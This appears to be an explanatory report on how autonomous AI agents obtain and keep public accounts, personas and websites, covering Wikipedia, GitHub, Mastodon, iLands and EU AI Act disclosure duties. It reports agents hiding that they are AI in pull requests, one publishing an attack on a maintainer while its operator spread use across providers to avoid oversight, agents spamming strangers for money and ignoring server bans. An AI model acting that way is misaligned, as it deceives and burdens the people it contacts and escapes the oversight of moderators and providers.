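# Public accounts and lasting identities for autonomous AI agents

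## What a public identity is for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out many steps online, with little or no human approval of each one. Some agents now work in public under a lasting name. They have accounts on social media or on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code. They publish websites, and over weeks and months they leave a record that anyone can look up. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can change or stop it. Its persona is the name, history and manner it shows the public, which may span several accounts and sites.

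One such persona appeared on Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, when an account named TomWikiAssist began writing about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account replied that it was an agent using Claude, Anthropic's language model, through an open-source agent program called OpenClaw. It posted a notice saying so on its user page. An editor blocked it. "Tom" then wrote about the block on its own blog and on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that had opened that January (WYSU, 2026).

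What could an editor who met Tom that week know? The edits were there, with their dates. So was the blog, where the same name complained about the same events; 

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a passage in which the agent, Tom, lists three of its articles and adds, "I chose them." Nearly everything else about Tom rested on the account's own claims. Tom volunteered the full name of a man it described as its operator, but editors could not tell whether the name was right, and some wondered whether there was an agent at all.

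One piece of outside evidence came from an editor who had posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in systems that run on Claude. The account then fell silent, which fits with Claude having been behind it, though a human playing along could also have stopped typing. About a week later another editor tried the string again and nothing happened. The account and its name were the same as before, but code changes on GitHub suggested that the operator had altered the program in the meantime.

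### From declared bots to agents with names

Automated accounts are much older than Tom. Wikipedia has had bots for more than two decades, and early Twitter had many scripted accounts that posted earthquake readings or lines of verse. Most followed a fixed script to do one job, and their owners usually declared them as bots. The rules developed for these bots focus on speed and volume. In a debate that The Wikipedian covered, some Wikipedia editors pointed out that an agent can keep to a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did.

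An early persona of the newer kind was Truth Terminal, an account on X (formerly Twitter) that first posted on 17 June 2024, according to Know Your Meme. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had further trained an open language model from the Llama family on conversations with a modified version of Claude. In July the investor Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin. Traders then created a cryptocurrency in response to its posts, and by October the bot's share was worth over a million dollars, as CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* recounts. Ayrey said the bot was only partly autonomous and often relied on human discretion, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. A fact-checking note by an X user, preserved in the Birdwatch Archive (2024), said that the bot wrote the text and Ayrey chose what to post.

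The AI Village is more open about its workings. AI Digest, a charity, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025, and the number of agents has grown from four to more than fifteen. Each agent gets its own Linux computer, a Google account and a GitHub account, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Staff tell the agents to ask for approval before they contact people or post on sites for humans. On the project's first anniversary, one agent posted a charity appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. The agent began by giving its name, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then said it was one of a group of AI agents run by AI Digest.

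OpenClaw made this accessible to hobbyists. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and roughly 388,000 GitHub users had starred it by August 2026, according to Plushcap's summary of an interview with its maintainers. An owner installs it, connects it to a model and a chat service such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and can then let it work unattended.

### Five things behind one name

In the CIP interview, Ayrey himself asked, "But what is the agent here?" and wondered whether it was the model, the ideas in it, or the bot that posted. Scholars have not settled the question either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame an AI "self", including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a single running instance, and a character.

 

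*How to Count AIs* (2026) examines, for purposes of legal liability, what separates one agent from another and when an agent persists over time. The philosophical questions can stay open here. Someone making the practical decision whether to block an account or accept its code needs to know what a given piece of evidence indicates.

| | What it is | What a stranger sees of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the text | Usually nothing beyond what the account states |
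| Running program | The software that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its actions | Usually nothing |
| Persona | The name, history and manner | Posts, profile, tone |
| Account | A platform's record, with a login | Handle, start date, activity |
| Operator | The person or organisation in control | A name, if someone gives one |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, draw related distinctions for security engineers between the model, the configured agent, the process running at a given moment, and the authority a human has delegated to the agent. They note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. They treat persona and credentials together as parts of the agent, but on public sites the two don't always go together, so it helps to keep them separate.

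Experimenters already vary some of these parts one at a time. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. One experiment changed only the personality file, another only the model, and another only the operating rules. Operators also change individual parts, for more ordinary reasons.

The model is the easiest part of an agent to replace. OpenClaw's *Models CLI* page documents a chat command that switches a session to another model without a restart. OpenClaw can also switch automatically when the usual model fails, if the operator has listed fallbacks. In March 2026 Anthropic limited some subscribers' use of Claude in open agent programs, and Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how owners could move their agents to open models. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on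 Me*, the operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, rotated between providers so that no single company saw everything.

The program that runs a persona can also change. Nous Research offers a tool that moves an OpenClaw agent to its own agent program, Hermes, by copying the personality file and converting the memories. An outsider might never notice the change. When the AI Village ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different program, its staff saw no major difference in competence over four months, though they could observe the agents far more closely than a stranger on GitHub could.

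An agent's persona can change while its account stays the same. OpenClaw publishes a prompt that has an agent rewrite its personality file to include strong opinions, less corporate language and permission to swear. Gradual changes are harder to notice. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper about another agent program, gives the example of an agent named "code-reviewer" whose personality file has drifted towards that of a general assistant. The software that assigns work looks the agent up by name, so it still sends it code to review. The program has no mechanism for detecting the drift.

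Tom lost an account and kept the rest, but an agent can also lose track of an account that still exists. Binksmith reports that a Village agent will sometimes drop its Twitter account from its notes and never tweet again.

An agent's operator can also change. An OpenClaw agent's persona fits in one folder, and the documentation explains how to copy it to a new machine. If an owner sold the folder and the logins, the buyer could keep the same model and program, and readers would see the same name and tone even though a different person was in charge.

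### How a persona lasts

A language model by itself keeps nothing between sessions. The program that runs it has to supply the continuity, mostly as text. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent, Ada, whose identity is stored entirely outside the model. The program inserts a fixed identity statement at every call, and in each session it also provides a document that lists eleven values and how each can go wrong.

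OpenClaw works with a folder of plain text files, described on its *Agent workspace* page. SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md the name and an emoji, and AGENTS.md the operating rules. The agent also keeps a daily log and, in MEMORY.md, a shorter store of lasting facts and decisions. The program places the main files in the model's input on every turn, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains, and by default truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters. These files give the model its name, such as Tom, and a record of what Tom did the day before, so it can continue from there.

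OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent, "Each session, you wake up fresh," and says the files "are your memory". It also invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is, and asks it to tell the user when it does. That user is the operator, so people who deal with the agent in public get no notice. *Behavioral Determinants* denied its agents permission to write to SOUL.md to keep their personalities from drifting during the experiment.

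With only its files, the agent would stay idle until somebody wrote to it, so OpenClaw also runs it on a timer. By default, OpenClaw starts a "heartbeat" turn about every thirty minutes, in which the agent can check its inbox, calendar or mentions. OpenClaw's *Automation* page describes a separate scheduler for jobs at exact times. A post at four in the morning therefore shows only that a timer was running. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template tells the agent to ask before it sends emails, tweets or public posts, but the operator can edit that file.

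The last ingredient is the login, which OpenClaw stores separately from the persona files. It also warns owners not to put secrets in the folder's backup. Someone who copies the folder therefore gets Tom's manner and memories, but not Tom's accounts. A stolen login gives the thief control of the account, to write in any manner. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how Village agents also use their accounts as memory, leaving handoff notes and lessons for later sessions.

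This makes an agent's continuity patchy. OpenClaw's rules keep MEMORY.md out of group chats to prevent private details from leaking, so an agent that has forgotten a stranger's earlier conversation may be running without that file. A smooth conversation is also weak evidence that an agent has kept its identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents resumed a seemingly normal exchange but, when asked who was speaking, answered as the underlying model ("I'm Claude, an AI assistant"). The experiments covered one model family in one set-up, so how common this is elsewhere is unknown.

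*Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving agents much more continuity than this, because a lasting identity lets others judge an agent by its track record instead of its claims about itself. The argument has some merit, but the identity in this design consists of memories, notes, skills and contacts, which are again stored data that an operator can copy or edit. It is also unclear whether a track record is still informative after the agent's model changes.

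### Three questions about any agent account

People dealing with an unfamiliar account mostly want to know whether it is a machine, how many accounts its operator runs, and who is responsible for it. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

Tom admitted to being a machine as soon as editors flagged its work. The editors still did not know how many other accounts the operator had, and the name Tom later supplied could have been invented. The admission also did not reveal the operator's possible role in what Tom wrote. He eventually told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that Tom write about its experience on Wikipedia, as Gizmodo reported. One Wikipedia editor thought the distinction between an agent and a human pretending to be one was academic, since the site would handle both in the same way. That is a fair position for deciding on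 a block, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted to know who had decided to publish the complaint.

An account may disclose that it is an AI to some people and not to others. In February 2026, a persona named Kai Gritun was sending code to open-source projects. *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol) reports that it opened more than a hundred pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in two weeks, and that well-known projects accepted some of them without any disclosure that an AI was involved. Yet the persona introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent" in an email to one maintainer, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). A maintainer who had read both the pull requests and the email would have known that Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but not how many such accounts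 its operator had.

Counting accounts has the same limits. Even if a platform could prove that each member held exactly one account, a member could still hand that account to an agent, and the platform might never learn the member's name. An operator with many accounts is also not necessarily deceiving anyone. AI Digest, for example, runs more than fifteen agents and says so publicly.

A verified name on an account gives a victim or a regulator someone to contact. It doesn't show whether that person or a program wrote a particular post, or whether the same person has other accounts under other names.

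## Opening an account or website for an agent

Before an agent can build up a record, somebody has to open an account for it. The kind of account affects what strangers see and whom the platform holds responsible. GitHub gives an operator three options. The agent can use the operator's personal account. It can use a machine account, GitHub's term for an account that a human registers for automated tasks and takes responsibility for. Or it can act through an app, a program with its own name on GitHub and limited permissions.

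Open-source maintainers now deal with the results of this choice every day. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents opened more than 40 per cent of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March.

### Personal account, machine account or app

GitHub's current terms of service, in effect since 27 April 2026, allow only humans to create accounts and forbid registration by "bots" or other automated methods. An agent that fills in the sign-up form by itself breaches the terms, even if it openly says it is an agent. The same agent can have a machine account if a person sets it up, accepts the terms on its behalf, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner remains ultimately responsible.

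A person or legal entity may keep one free account, plus one free machine account used only for automated tasks. This is enough for a hobbyist with one agent, but someone with three agents cannot give each of them a free account.

GitHub asks for little proof of who is responsible for an account. It requires an email address, but a real name is optional unless the person signs up for a company or pays for the account. The owner of a free machine account can therefore be fully responsible under the contract even if GitHub has only their webmail address. A maintainer reading the agent's code usually has even less information about the owner.

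GitHub's guide to account types says that user accounts are intended for humans and that the site attributes every action to the account that took it. If an agent opens a pull request through its operator's personal account, the maintainer can at least see from the username and profile who is responsible, but can't tell that a program wrote the code unless the operator mentions it. The agent's mistakes also become part of the operator's own history, where they are hard to separate later.

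A machine account keeps an agent's history separate from its owner's. However, sv0's *GitHub Bot Identity* (2026), a software project's notes on giving agents separate identities, notes that such an account looks like a regular user's, since it can have any username and picture and has no "[bot]" badge. Whether a stranger can tell that it belongs to a machine depends on what the owner writes in the profile.

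*Migrating from GitHub bot user to GitHub App* (2026), a developer's guide, shows that GitHub's naming convention labels apps as bots. The name on an app's commits (saved changes to the code) ends in "[bot]", and so does the first half of its email address. An app is also easier to restrict than a login to the operator's personal account, which would give the agent access to far more. In the set-up that sv0 describes, the operator lets the app write pull requests but only read the code, and the app uses access tokens that expire after an hour.

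The drawback is that somebody has to install the app first. According to GitHub's developer documentation, an app acting under its own name can access resources belonging to the user or organisation that installed it. That suits an agent working for a team that wants it there, but not one like Kai Gritun, which approached projects unasked. So the option that marks agents most clearly is mostly open to those a project has already let in, and uninvited agents tend to use accounts that look human.

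| | Who sets it up | What a reader of a pull request sees | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | The operator | The operator's username and profile | One free account per person or legal entity |
| Machine account | A human who accepts the terms for it | A username and profile like any other | One free machine account per owner, for automated tasks only |
| App | A developer creates it and a project's owner installs it | A name ending in "[bot]" | Acts only where someone has installed it |

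A reader may also check the names on the individual commits in a pull request, but until recently these were very weak evidence of authorship. Git, the software that records the changes, accepts whatever author name and email the sender's computer supplies, so an agent's commits can carry its operator's name or a stranger's. In October, GitHub began recording which logged-in account sent each commit and showing it beside the claimed author, according to *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026). Projects can also refuse commits when the committer's email does not match one that the sending account has verified. Both measures help against forged names, but they identify only an account.

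### Sites that want to be asked first

Unlike GitHub, which does not review machine accounts before they start work, English Wikipedia reviews bots first. Under its long-standing bot policy, an operator describes the planned task in a public request, and volunteers from the Bot Approvals Group discuss it. They usually want to see a short trial before they approve the bot. Administrators may block a bot that runs without approval. TomWikiAssist started writing articles without going through this process.

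Tom might not have passed. The procedure suits a script that does one job, such as repairing dead links, because volunteers can read the task description, check some sample edits and expect later edits to look the same. Tom, however, picked its own subjects. Its operator could also change the model or the instructions after the trial, in which case volunteers could infer little about later edits from the samples.

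Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers whose members can follow one another across servers. Together with similar software, it makes up what users call the fediverse. Each server's administrators, rather than a single authority, decide whom to admit, and their rules on agents differ even about what counts as an offence.

Mastodon's *Community Standards*, which cover two of the largest servers, mastodon.social and mastodon.online, require members to disclose AI-generated material and prohibit accounts that post mainly or only such material. An agent whose posts all come from a language model is therefore prohibited even if it discloses this.

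Hachyderm, another server, regulates conduct instead. Its *Bot and Post Automation* requires every bot to verify with the server's staff and tick the "bot" box in its profile. Nearly all bots must also add a hashtag to each post so that members can filter them out. A bot may normally make no more than five automated posts a day. It may answer someone who tags it, but it may not join conversations because of a keyword or keep replying in a thread after a single tag. Staff can limit or ban a bot that breaks these rules. An agent could follow them all if its operator is willing to give up the spontaneity that many agent projects advertise.

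Smaller communities often care most about having someone to contact. tucson.social's *Automation Guidelines* ask bot owners to tick the bot box and to name themselves and a way to reach them in the bot's public profile. These steps are easy, and they give a moderator more information about the owner than GitHub's terms give a maintainer.

Some servers also screen the application itself. According to mastodon.help's server directory, *Single Instance view*, mastodon.art's staff will not approve account requests that look as if an AI wrote them. Another server in the directory, whose rules are called the Dragon's Cave Etiquette, receives so much sign-up spam that it asks applicants to introduce themselves and quote a password hidden in the rules.

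Administrators have to spend time reading applications, and they will sometimes misjudge them. Kyle Kingsbury, in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, describes screening out machine-written applications while knowing that each mistake "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community". Kingsbury sees no robust way to reject such applications without also rejecting people. A rule about style is likely to do the most harm to people such as a shy applicant who writes two stiff sentences or someone who used a chatbot to polish their English.

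### What one agent found on a dozen servers

In March 2026, a self-described agent called Andy published *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, about how these rules were applied to it. Andy writes that it had set the bot flag and had told another user that it kept memory files and took direction from an operator. Moderators cited that post and others when they suspended the account, explaining that the server does not host generative AI accounts.

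Andy concludes that it lost the account because it was honest. This is partly right, since the honest post supplied the evidence. But the server's rule also covers AI accounts that hide what they are, so an agent that had kept quiet would have been breaking the same rule, though it would have been less likely to be caught.

In the post, Andy is more optimistic about the alternatives than its own list justifies. It says it still has accounts on seven other servers and that most of them are fine with its presence, but the list shows only one working account, on toot.wales, where it had posted "without issue". Three of the others were waiting for confirmation, and three would not let it log in. Six months later the administrators of toot.wales were charging agents a fee.

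Some of the resistance comes from how declared agents behave once they have accounts. In a March post copied by the reader site Elektrine (2026), a moderator accepts that agents may have a place on some servers, or on servers of their own. But they write that, with one or two exceptions, the agents they had seen behaved like spammers in some way, even those with an "automated" label. This is one person's impression, and moderators see the worst accounts more often than the harmless ones.

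### The agent's own website

An agent can get a website without anyone reviewing an application. Andy has one, and so does Ulrika Mulberry, an AI "alchemist-author" whom the agent platform iLands features on its home page. The operator needs a domain name from a company called a registrar and a host to keep the site's files on its servers.

Registrars for common endings such as .com work under contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. They must collect the buyer's name, postal address, email address and telephone number, and check that the email address or telephone number works. This check shows that someone can be reached, but not that the name is true. Public look-up services now usually hide the personal details. A commercial host typically asks for a means of payment and agreement to its terms, while a free host may ask for only an email address.

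Either the registrar or the host can take a site down. If the host deletes the pages, the operator can put a copy elsewhere under the same domain, but if the registrar suspends the domain, the address stops working even though the files still exist. GitHub's terms also apply to any site published through it, and the company may remove content that breaks the law or its policies.

Wikipedia's editors don't control an agent's blog, so after they blocked Tom, it could go on writing about them there under the same name. It is usually more useful to send a complaint about an agent's site to the host first, because the host controls the pages.

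### A letter about closed doors

In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a letter whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent running on Claude (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). According to the letter, the sender's operator had given it a server, a digital wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It was not allowed to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

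After twenty hours the sender reported that identity verification had blocked it "zero times". Several cruder obstacles had:

- Captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, stopped it at four Mastodon servers, at the newsletter site Substack and at most servers of Lemmy, a Reddit-like network.
- GitHub refused the connection because the address belonged to a data centre. Hacker News, a forum for programmers, let it register and then hid its posts from everyone else.
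- A large Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old.
- Payment and freelance services, among them Stripe, PayPal and Fiverr, would have taken two days to release any earnings.
- Reddit's sign-up page needed a full web browser, which would not fit in the memory of the agent's small server.

The zero doesn't show how well an identity check would have worked, because the sender, by its own account, never reached one. The payment delay and the seven-day rule also look like bigger obstacles than they are, because the operator had set a 24-hour deadline, and an agent with a month to spare could wait.

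The sender's main complaint was that honesty didn't help it. It said that it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but that sites refused it exactly as they would a silent scraper. "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled," it wrote, arguing that this design rewards concealment.

A captcha blocks an agent before anyone has read what it writes, but some sites do allow automated accounts. GitHub permits machine accounts, and Hachyderm has a verification procedure for bots. GitHub requires a human to take responsibility for a machine account, however, so an agent that may not use its operator's identity cannot get one. In that case, the operator's rule against using that identity blocked the agent at least as much as GitHub's filter did. GitHub's refusal also happened to match its terms, which would have forbidden the agent to register itself from any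 address.

The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, and Andy's experience on mastodon.social supports it. If a site bans all AI accounts, an agent gains nothing at sign-up by disclosing that it is an AI. A site's staff may still prefer a total ban because they don't want to judge agents one by one, but fewer agents are then likely to disclose that they are AIs.

It is unclear who wrote the letter. When a commenter suggested that the writer could be an "internet weirdo" pretending to be a machine, Schneier answered, "Possibly. Both of them read like AI speak," referring to this letter and a second one he had published with it. A person could have prompted a model to write the letter without any agent having tried those sites. The obstacles it lists are plausible, and each site's staff can check the ones that involve their site, but the letter is an unverified report of one attempt.

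### iLands and the administrators' bill

Several of Schneier's readers proposed letting bots in but charging them a fraction of a cent. Within two weeks, some Mastodon administrators were asking for much more. They had lost patience during a wave of unsolicited contact from agents, much of which reached the press through one company, iLands.

iLands lets people create agents and supplies what the agents need to act online. Its documentation says that they can have their own email addresses and contact people, subject to permissions, as Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, reports. The agents also have to pay their way. The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the system in a statement that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) posted as a screenshot. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, which the company calls tokens, and 1,000 of them buy about a dollar's worth of computing. An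 average agent used some 230 a day. At that rate the starting balance lasts between two and six weeks, after which the agent enters "Deep Rest" until someone tops it up.

Tang counted more than 27,000 agents at the time, of which 173 had run out of money and gone dormant, and said that iLands was covering much of the cost. Every agent had a reason to look for money, and many emailed strangers to find it. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) recounts that Smith, a freelancer, received over a dozen offers in three days, most of them to do his research for about $25, and disliked being undercut by software. One of the emails began by correcting a poem on his website's error page.

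*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other services on offer, including descriptions of surveillance footage and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica had also covered the emails. Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who writes about AI consciousness, estimated that he had received about forty of them in a week.

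Many of these emails disclosed that an AI had sent them. The one Kgomo received did, and added that "no is a complete answer". Recipients objected to the number of messages and to the requests for money, and a disclosure in the first line addressed neither objection. Even with the disclosure, Kgomo wondered who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Koebler confirmed that the company had added an unsubscribe link, and Tang said it was still reviewing rate limits and ways to stop several agents from writing to the same person. The denial may well be accurate, but it does little to excuse the company, because iLands had given thousands of agents a mailbox and a shrinking balance and so had little need to instruct them to ask for money.

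Mastodon administrators were meanwhile dealing with automated sign-ups. On 30 August, Szell (2026) reported that AI bots had driven attempted registrations on datasci.social up by more than 1,000 per cent within weeks. The server adopted the rule "Only human users", although Szell expected the bots to ignore it. A week later jaz (2026), an administrator of toot.wales, described an agent that had appealed its suspension. It went through the activities prohibited by the server's policy, argued that it had done none of them, and also wrote to the help line.

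The administrators of toot.wales then changed the policy. They now charge agents $100 to process an account and $10 for each email, and they require each agent to name a human owner who takes responsibility for it. On 16 September jaz published a message from an agent called Arkady, which had registered before reading these terms. Arkady said it could not meet them, apologised, and asked the staff to delete the account. In reply, jaz considered saying that Arkady should read the policy first next time and that it still owed $110.

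The same day, stux (2026), who runs mstdn.social, adopted a similar tariff in euros because agents had been ignoring that server's outright ban. The charge doubles for agents that ignore the new rule. Neither administrator reports having collected anything, and they probably couldn't, since they don't know whom to bill. The toot.wales policy did affect Arkady, though, and the demand for a named owner may have mattered as much as the price. An agent that reads rules will sometimes obey them, so it makes sense to show the rules before the registration form.

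The number of these sign-ups that came from iLands is uncertain. Szell, jaz and stux do not name the platform in their posts. The connection comes from proprietor (2026), a moderator of the server wandering.shop, who heard of sign-up spam on other servers, looked into it and found Smith's article about iLands. The company's own figures do not resolve the uncertainty. On 23 October, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* listed 77,508 active agents and 5,210 that had acted through connected accounts on outside social networks, all of them on X.

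Wandering.shop itself had escaped the wave. The moderator said this was because the server makes newcomers "knock first", so a person reviews each request before the account is created.

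## Meeting the legal duties to disclose

A Mastodon server can set rules only for agents seeking an account there. Some laws now require disclosure whichever site an agent uses. The broadest is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system no later than their first interaction with it.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An agent's operator is normally a deployer, but an operator who also built the agent can be both. A site such as GitHub that only carries an agent's posts is neither, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain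 AI systems* (2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | Source code, very short outputs, standard editing |
| Label deepfakes visibly | Deployer | Personal, non-professional use; a lighter rule for evident art, satire and fiction |
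| Label published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Personal, non-professional use; text that a human has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU legislators adopted in 2026, changed only one date in this table. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. That deadline has passed. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the duty to tell people had no grace period.

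The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €200,000 risks a fine of at most €6,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them.

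### What an agent has to tell people

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the best guide to how national authorities will apply it. Under the draft that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May, agents were to disclose that they were AI wherever they were likely to meet a person. But under the final text of 20 July, they must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting".

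The second half of that sentence has a weak basis in the Act. Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, so a court might find that the Commission went too far. Still, a provider that ignores the guidance is taking a risk, and following it takes one line of text. The AI Village agent that posted a charity appeal in April had already done roughly this when it gave its name and said that AI Digest ran it. Compliance is harder for an operator who wants to stay pseudonymous, because the Commission's stated reason for the rule is accountability, and an invented name would provide little of that.

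Providers can't predict everyone an agent will interact with, so the European Commission expects them to build disclosure into the agent's design and to instruct it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but each new person needs their own. The system must disclose again if someone asks what it is or seems to have taken it for a human, whereas the draft only encouraged this.

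The guidelines also list disclosures that are not enough on their own, including a statement in the terms of service or documentation, a mark that only software can read, and a vague word such as "assistant". Profiles are not on the list, but information that people can easily miss doesn't count as clear. A maintainer can review a pull request without ever opening the sender's profile, so a machine account that discloses only there that it is an AI probably falls short. The "[bot]" in an app's name is easier to see, but simple scripts have it too, and it doesn't identify the person behind the agent. A sentence at the top of the pull request would disclose the AI and identify the person: "This comes from an AI agent acting for Maria Keller."

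The exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission states that general awareness of AI agents is not enough, so an operator could not rely on the exception just by arguing that everybody on GitHub expects agents by now. One of the Commission's examples of an obvious case is a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, who have chosen to use it and know it is a tool. A maintainer who receives an unsolicited pull request has made no such choice, may be a hobbyist, and, if GitHub's overall figures are any guide, still gets more than half of such requests from people.

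The duty also depends on who sends the message. If the operator reads the agent's draft and sends it as their own message, the maintainer is dealing with a human who used a tool, and the provider owes no notice. It isn't enough that a human could have stepped in. This distinction is sensible, but a maintainer has no way to tell whether the operator reviewed a message, and an operator who has been caught has good reason to claim they did.

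### Faces, and text on public matters

The two labelling duties fall on deployers. The Commission reads the word "existing" in the Act's definition of a deepfake to include people who could plausibly exist, not only real people, and it mentions realistic AI-generated personas. A company that gives its agent a photorealistic human face may therefore have to label the picture, even if it shows no real person, but it does not have to label a cartoon lobster.

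Text needs a label if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The guidelines define such matters broadly, including politics, public health, and any scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. A fantasy novel would not qualify, but TomWikiAssist's articles on AI safety probably would have.

A deployer can avoid this label by having a human review the text. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and neither is suggesting a topic beforehand, which is all Tom's operator admitted to. A person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility, and the Commission expects their identity and contact details to be easy to find. A professional operator must therefore either label the agent's essays as AI-generated or have them reviewed and name who is responsible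 for them.

Hobbyists have neither duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The guidelines apply this exemption even to deepfakes that someone spreads on social media. It ends once a person regularly earns money from the activity, so someone whose iLands agent sells research for $25 a time could lose it quickly.

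This is a large gap for public agents, many of which belong to hobbyists. A reader can't tell an exempt blog from one that breaks the law unless they know who runs it and whether it makes money.

### Likes, shares and other actions

Agents also like and share posts, follow accounts and star projects, none of which produces text that could be labelled. If enough agents do this, people may think an opinion or a piece of software is more popular than it is.

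In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan (2025) argued that the EU AI Act is ambiguous about AI agents' actions but probably requires providers to mark them. The marking duty applies to the "outputs" of systems that generate text or other media. Elsewhere the Act's examples of outputs include "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", which would cover a purchase or a like. The words "such as" before the examples show that the list is not exhaustive. Many agents also express their actions as text, which the duty explicitly covers.

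An agent's request to a website is already structured text, so Chan proposed that the agent's provider add a field stating that an AI generated the request. The provider would sign the field cryptographically, so the website could check who had added it and whether anyone had altered it. Chan accepted that users could delete the field, but they would have a reason to keep it if many websites refused unmarked requests.

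Under the Commission's final guidelines, however, an agent's action needs a mark only if it results in generated text, images, audio or video that people perceive. The duty does not cover web requests and browser actions that nobody is meant to see directly, which the May draft had already excluded.

A like is slightly harder to classify because people see the total go up, but it isn't generated media, and the guidelines separately exclude very short sequences of numbers or symbols. A share mostly reproduces existing content, which the guidelines also exclude. Only a comment added to the share is clearly text that needs a mark.

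The duty to tell people about the AI could still apply, since the Commission includes actions that draw a human response. But it also requires an exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character", which a single like hardly has. Chan's reading of "outputs" was reasonable, but operators should now assume that likes, follows and plain shares need no disclosure under Article 50. The harm that worried Chan is still just as possible, and any remedy will have to come from the platforms' own labels or from other laws.

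Chan's brief did better in warning that, as AI content spreads, knowing that a machine made something will tell people little, and knowing whose machine it was will matter more. Chan thought Article 50 didn't require disclosing whose machine it was. Eight months later, the Commission asked that agents name the person they act for.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary document that helps companies show that they meet the marking and labelling duties. It doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, so an agent's provider has to choose its own way to meet that duty. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. OpenClaw and iLands are not on the list of signatories.

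### Who is the provider of a home-made agent?

A company that sells finished agents under its own brand is clearly the provider, and its customers are deployers or private users. An organisation that builds an agent for its own use under its own name is also a provider.

Responsibility for disclosure is harder to assign with OpenClaw. Its maintainers, the company that supplies the model (say, Anthropic) and the hobbyist who sets the agent up have all contributed, and each can say that the duty belongs to another.

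Anthropic can answer that Article 50 applies to AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them. The guidelines support this reading. If a company supplies only a model, the guidelines encourage it to help with disclosure but do not require it to.

The Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50, so OpenClaw's maintainers can't rely on it. They could argue that OpenClaw is only a component, because it can't generate text until someone connects a model, and the guidelines exempt open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. But OpenClaw comes with working rules, a timer and template files, and most people would call the result of a standard installation an OpenClaw agent.

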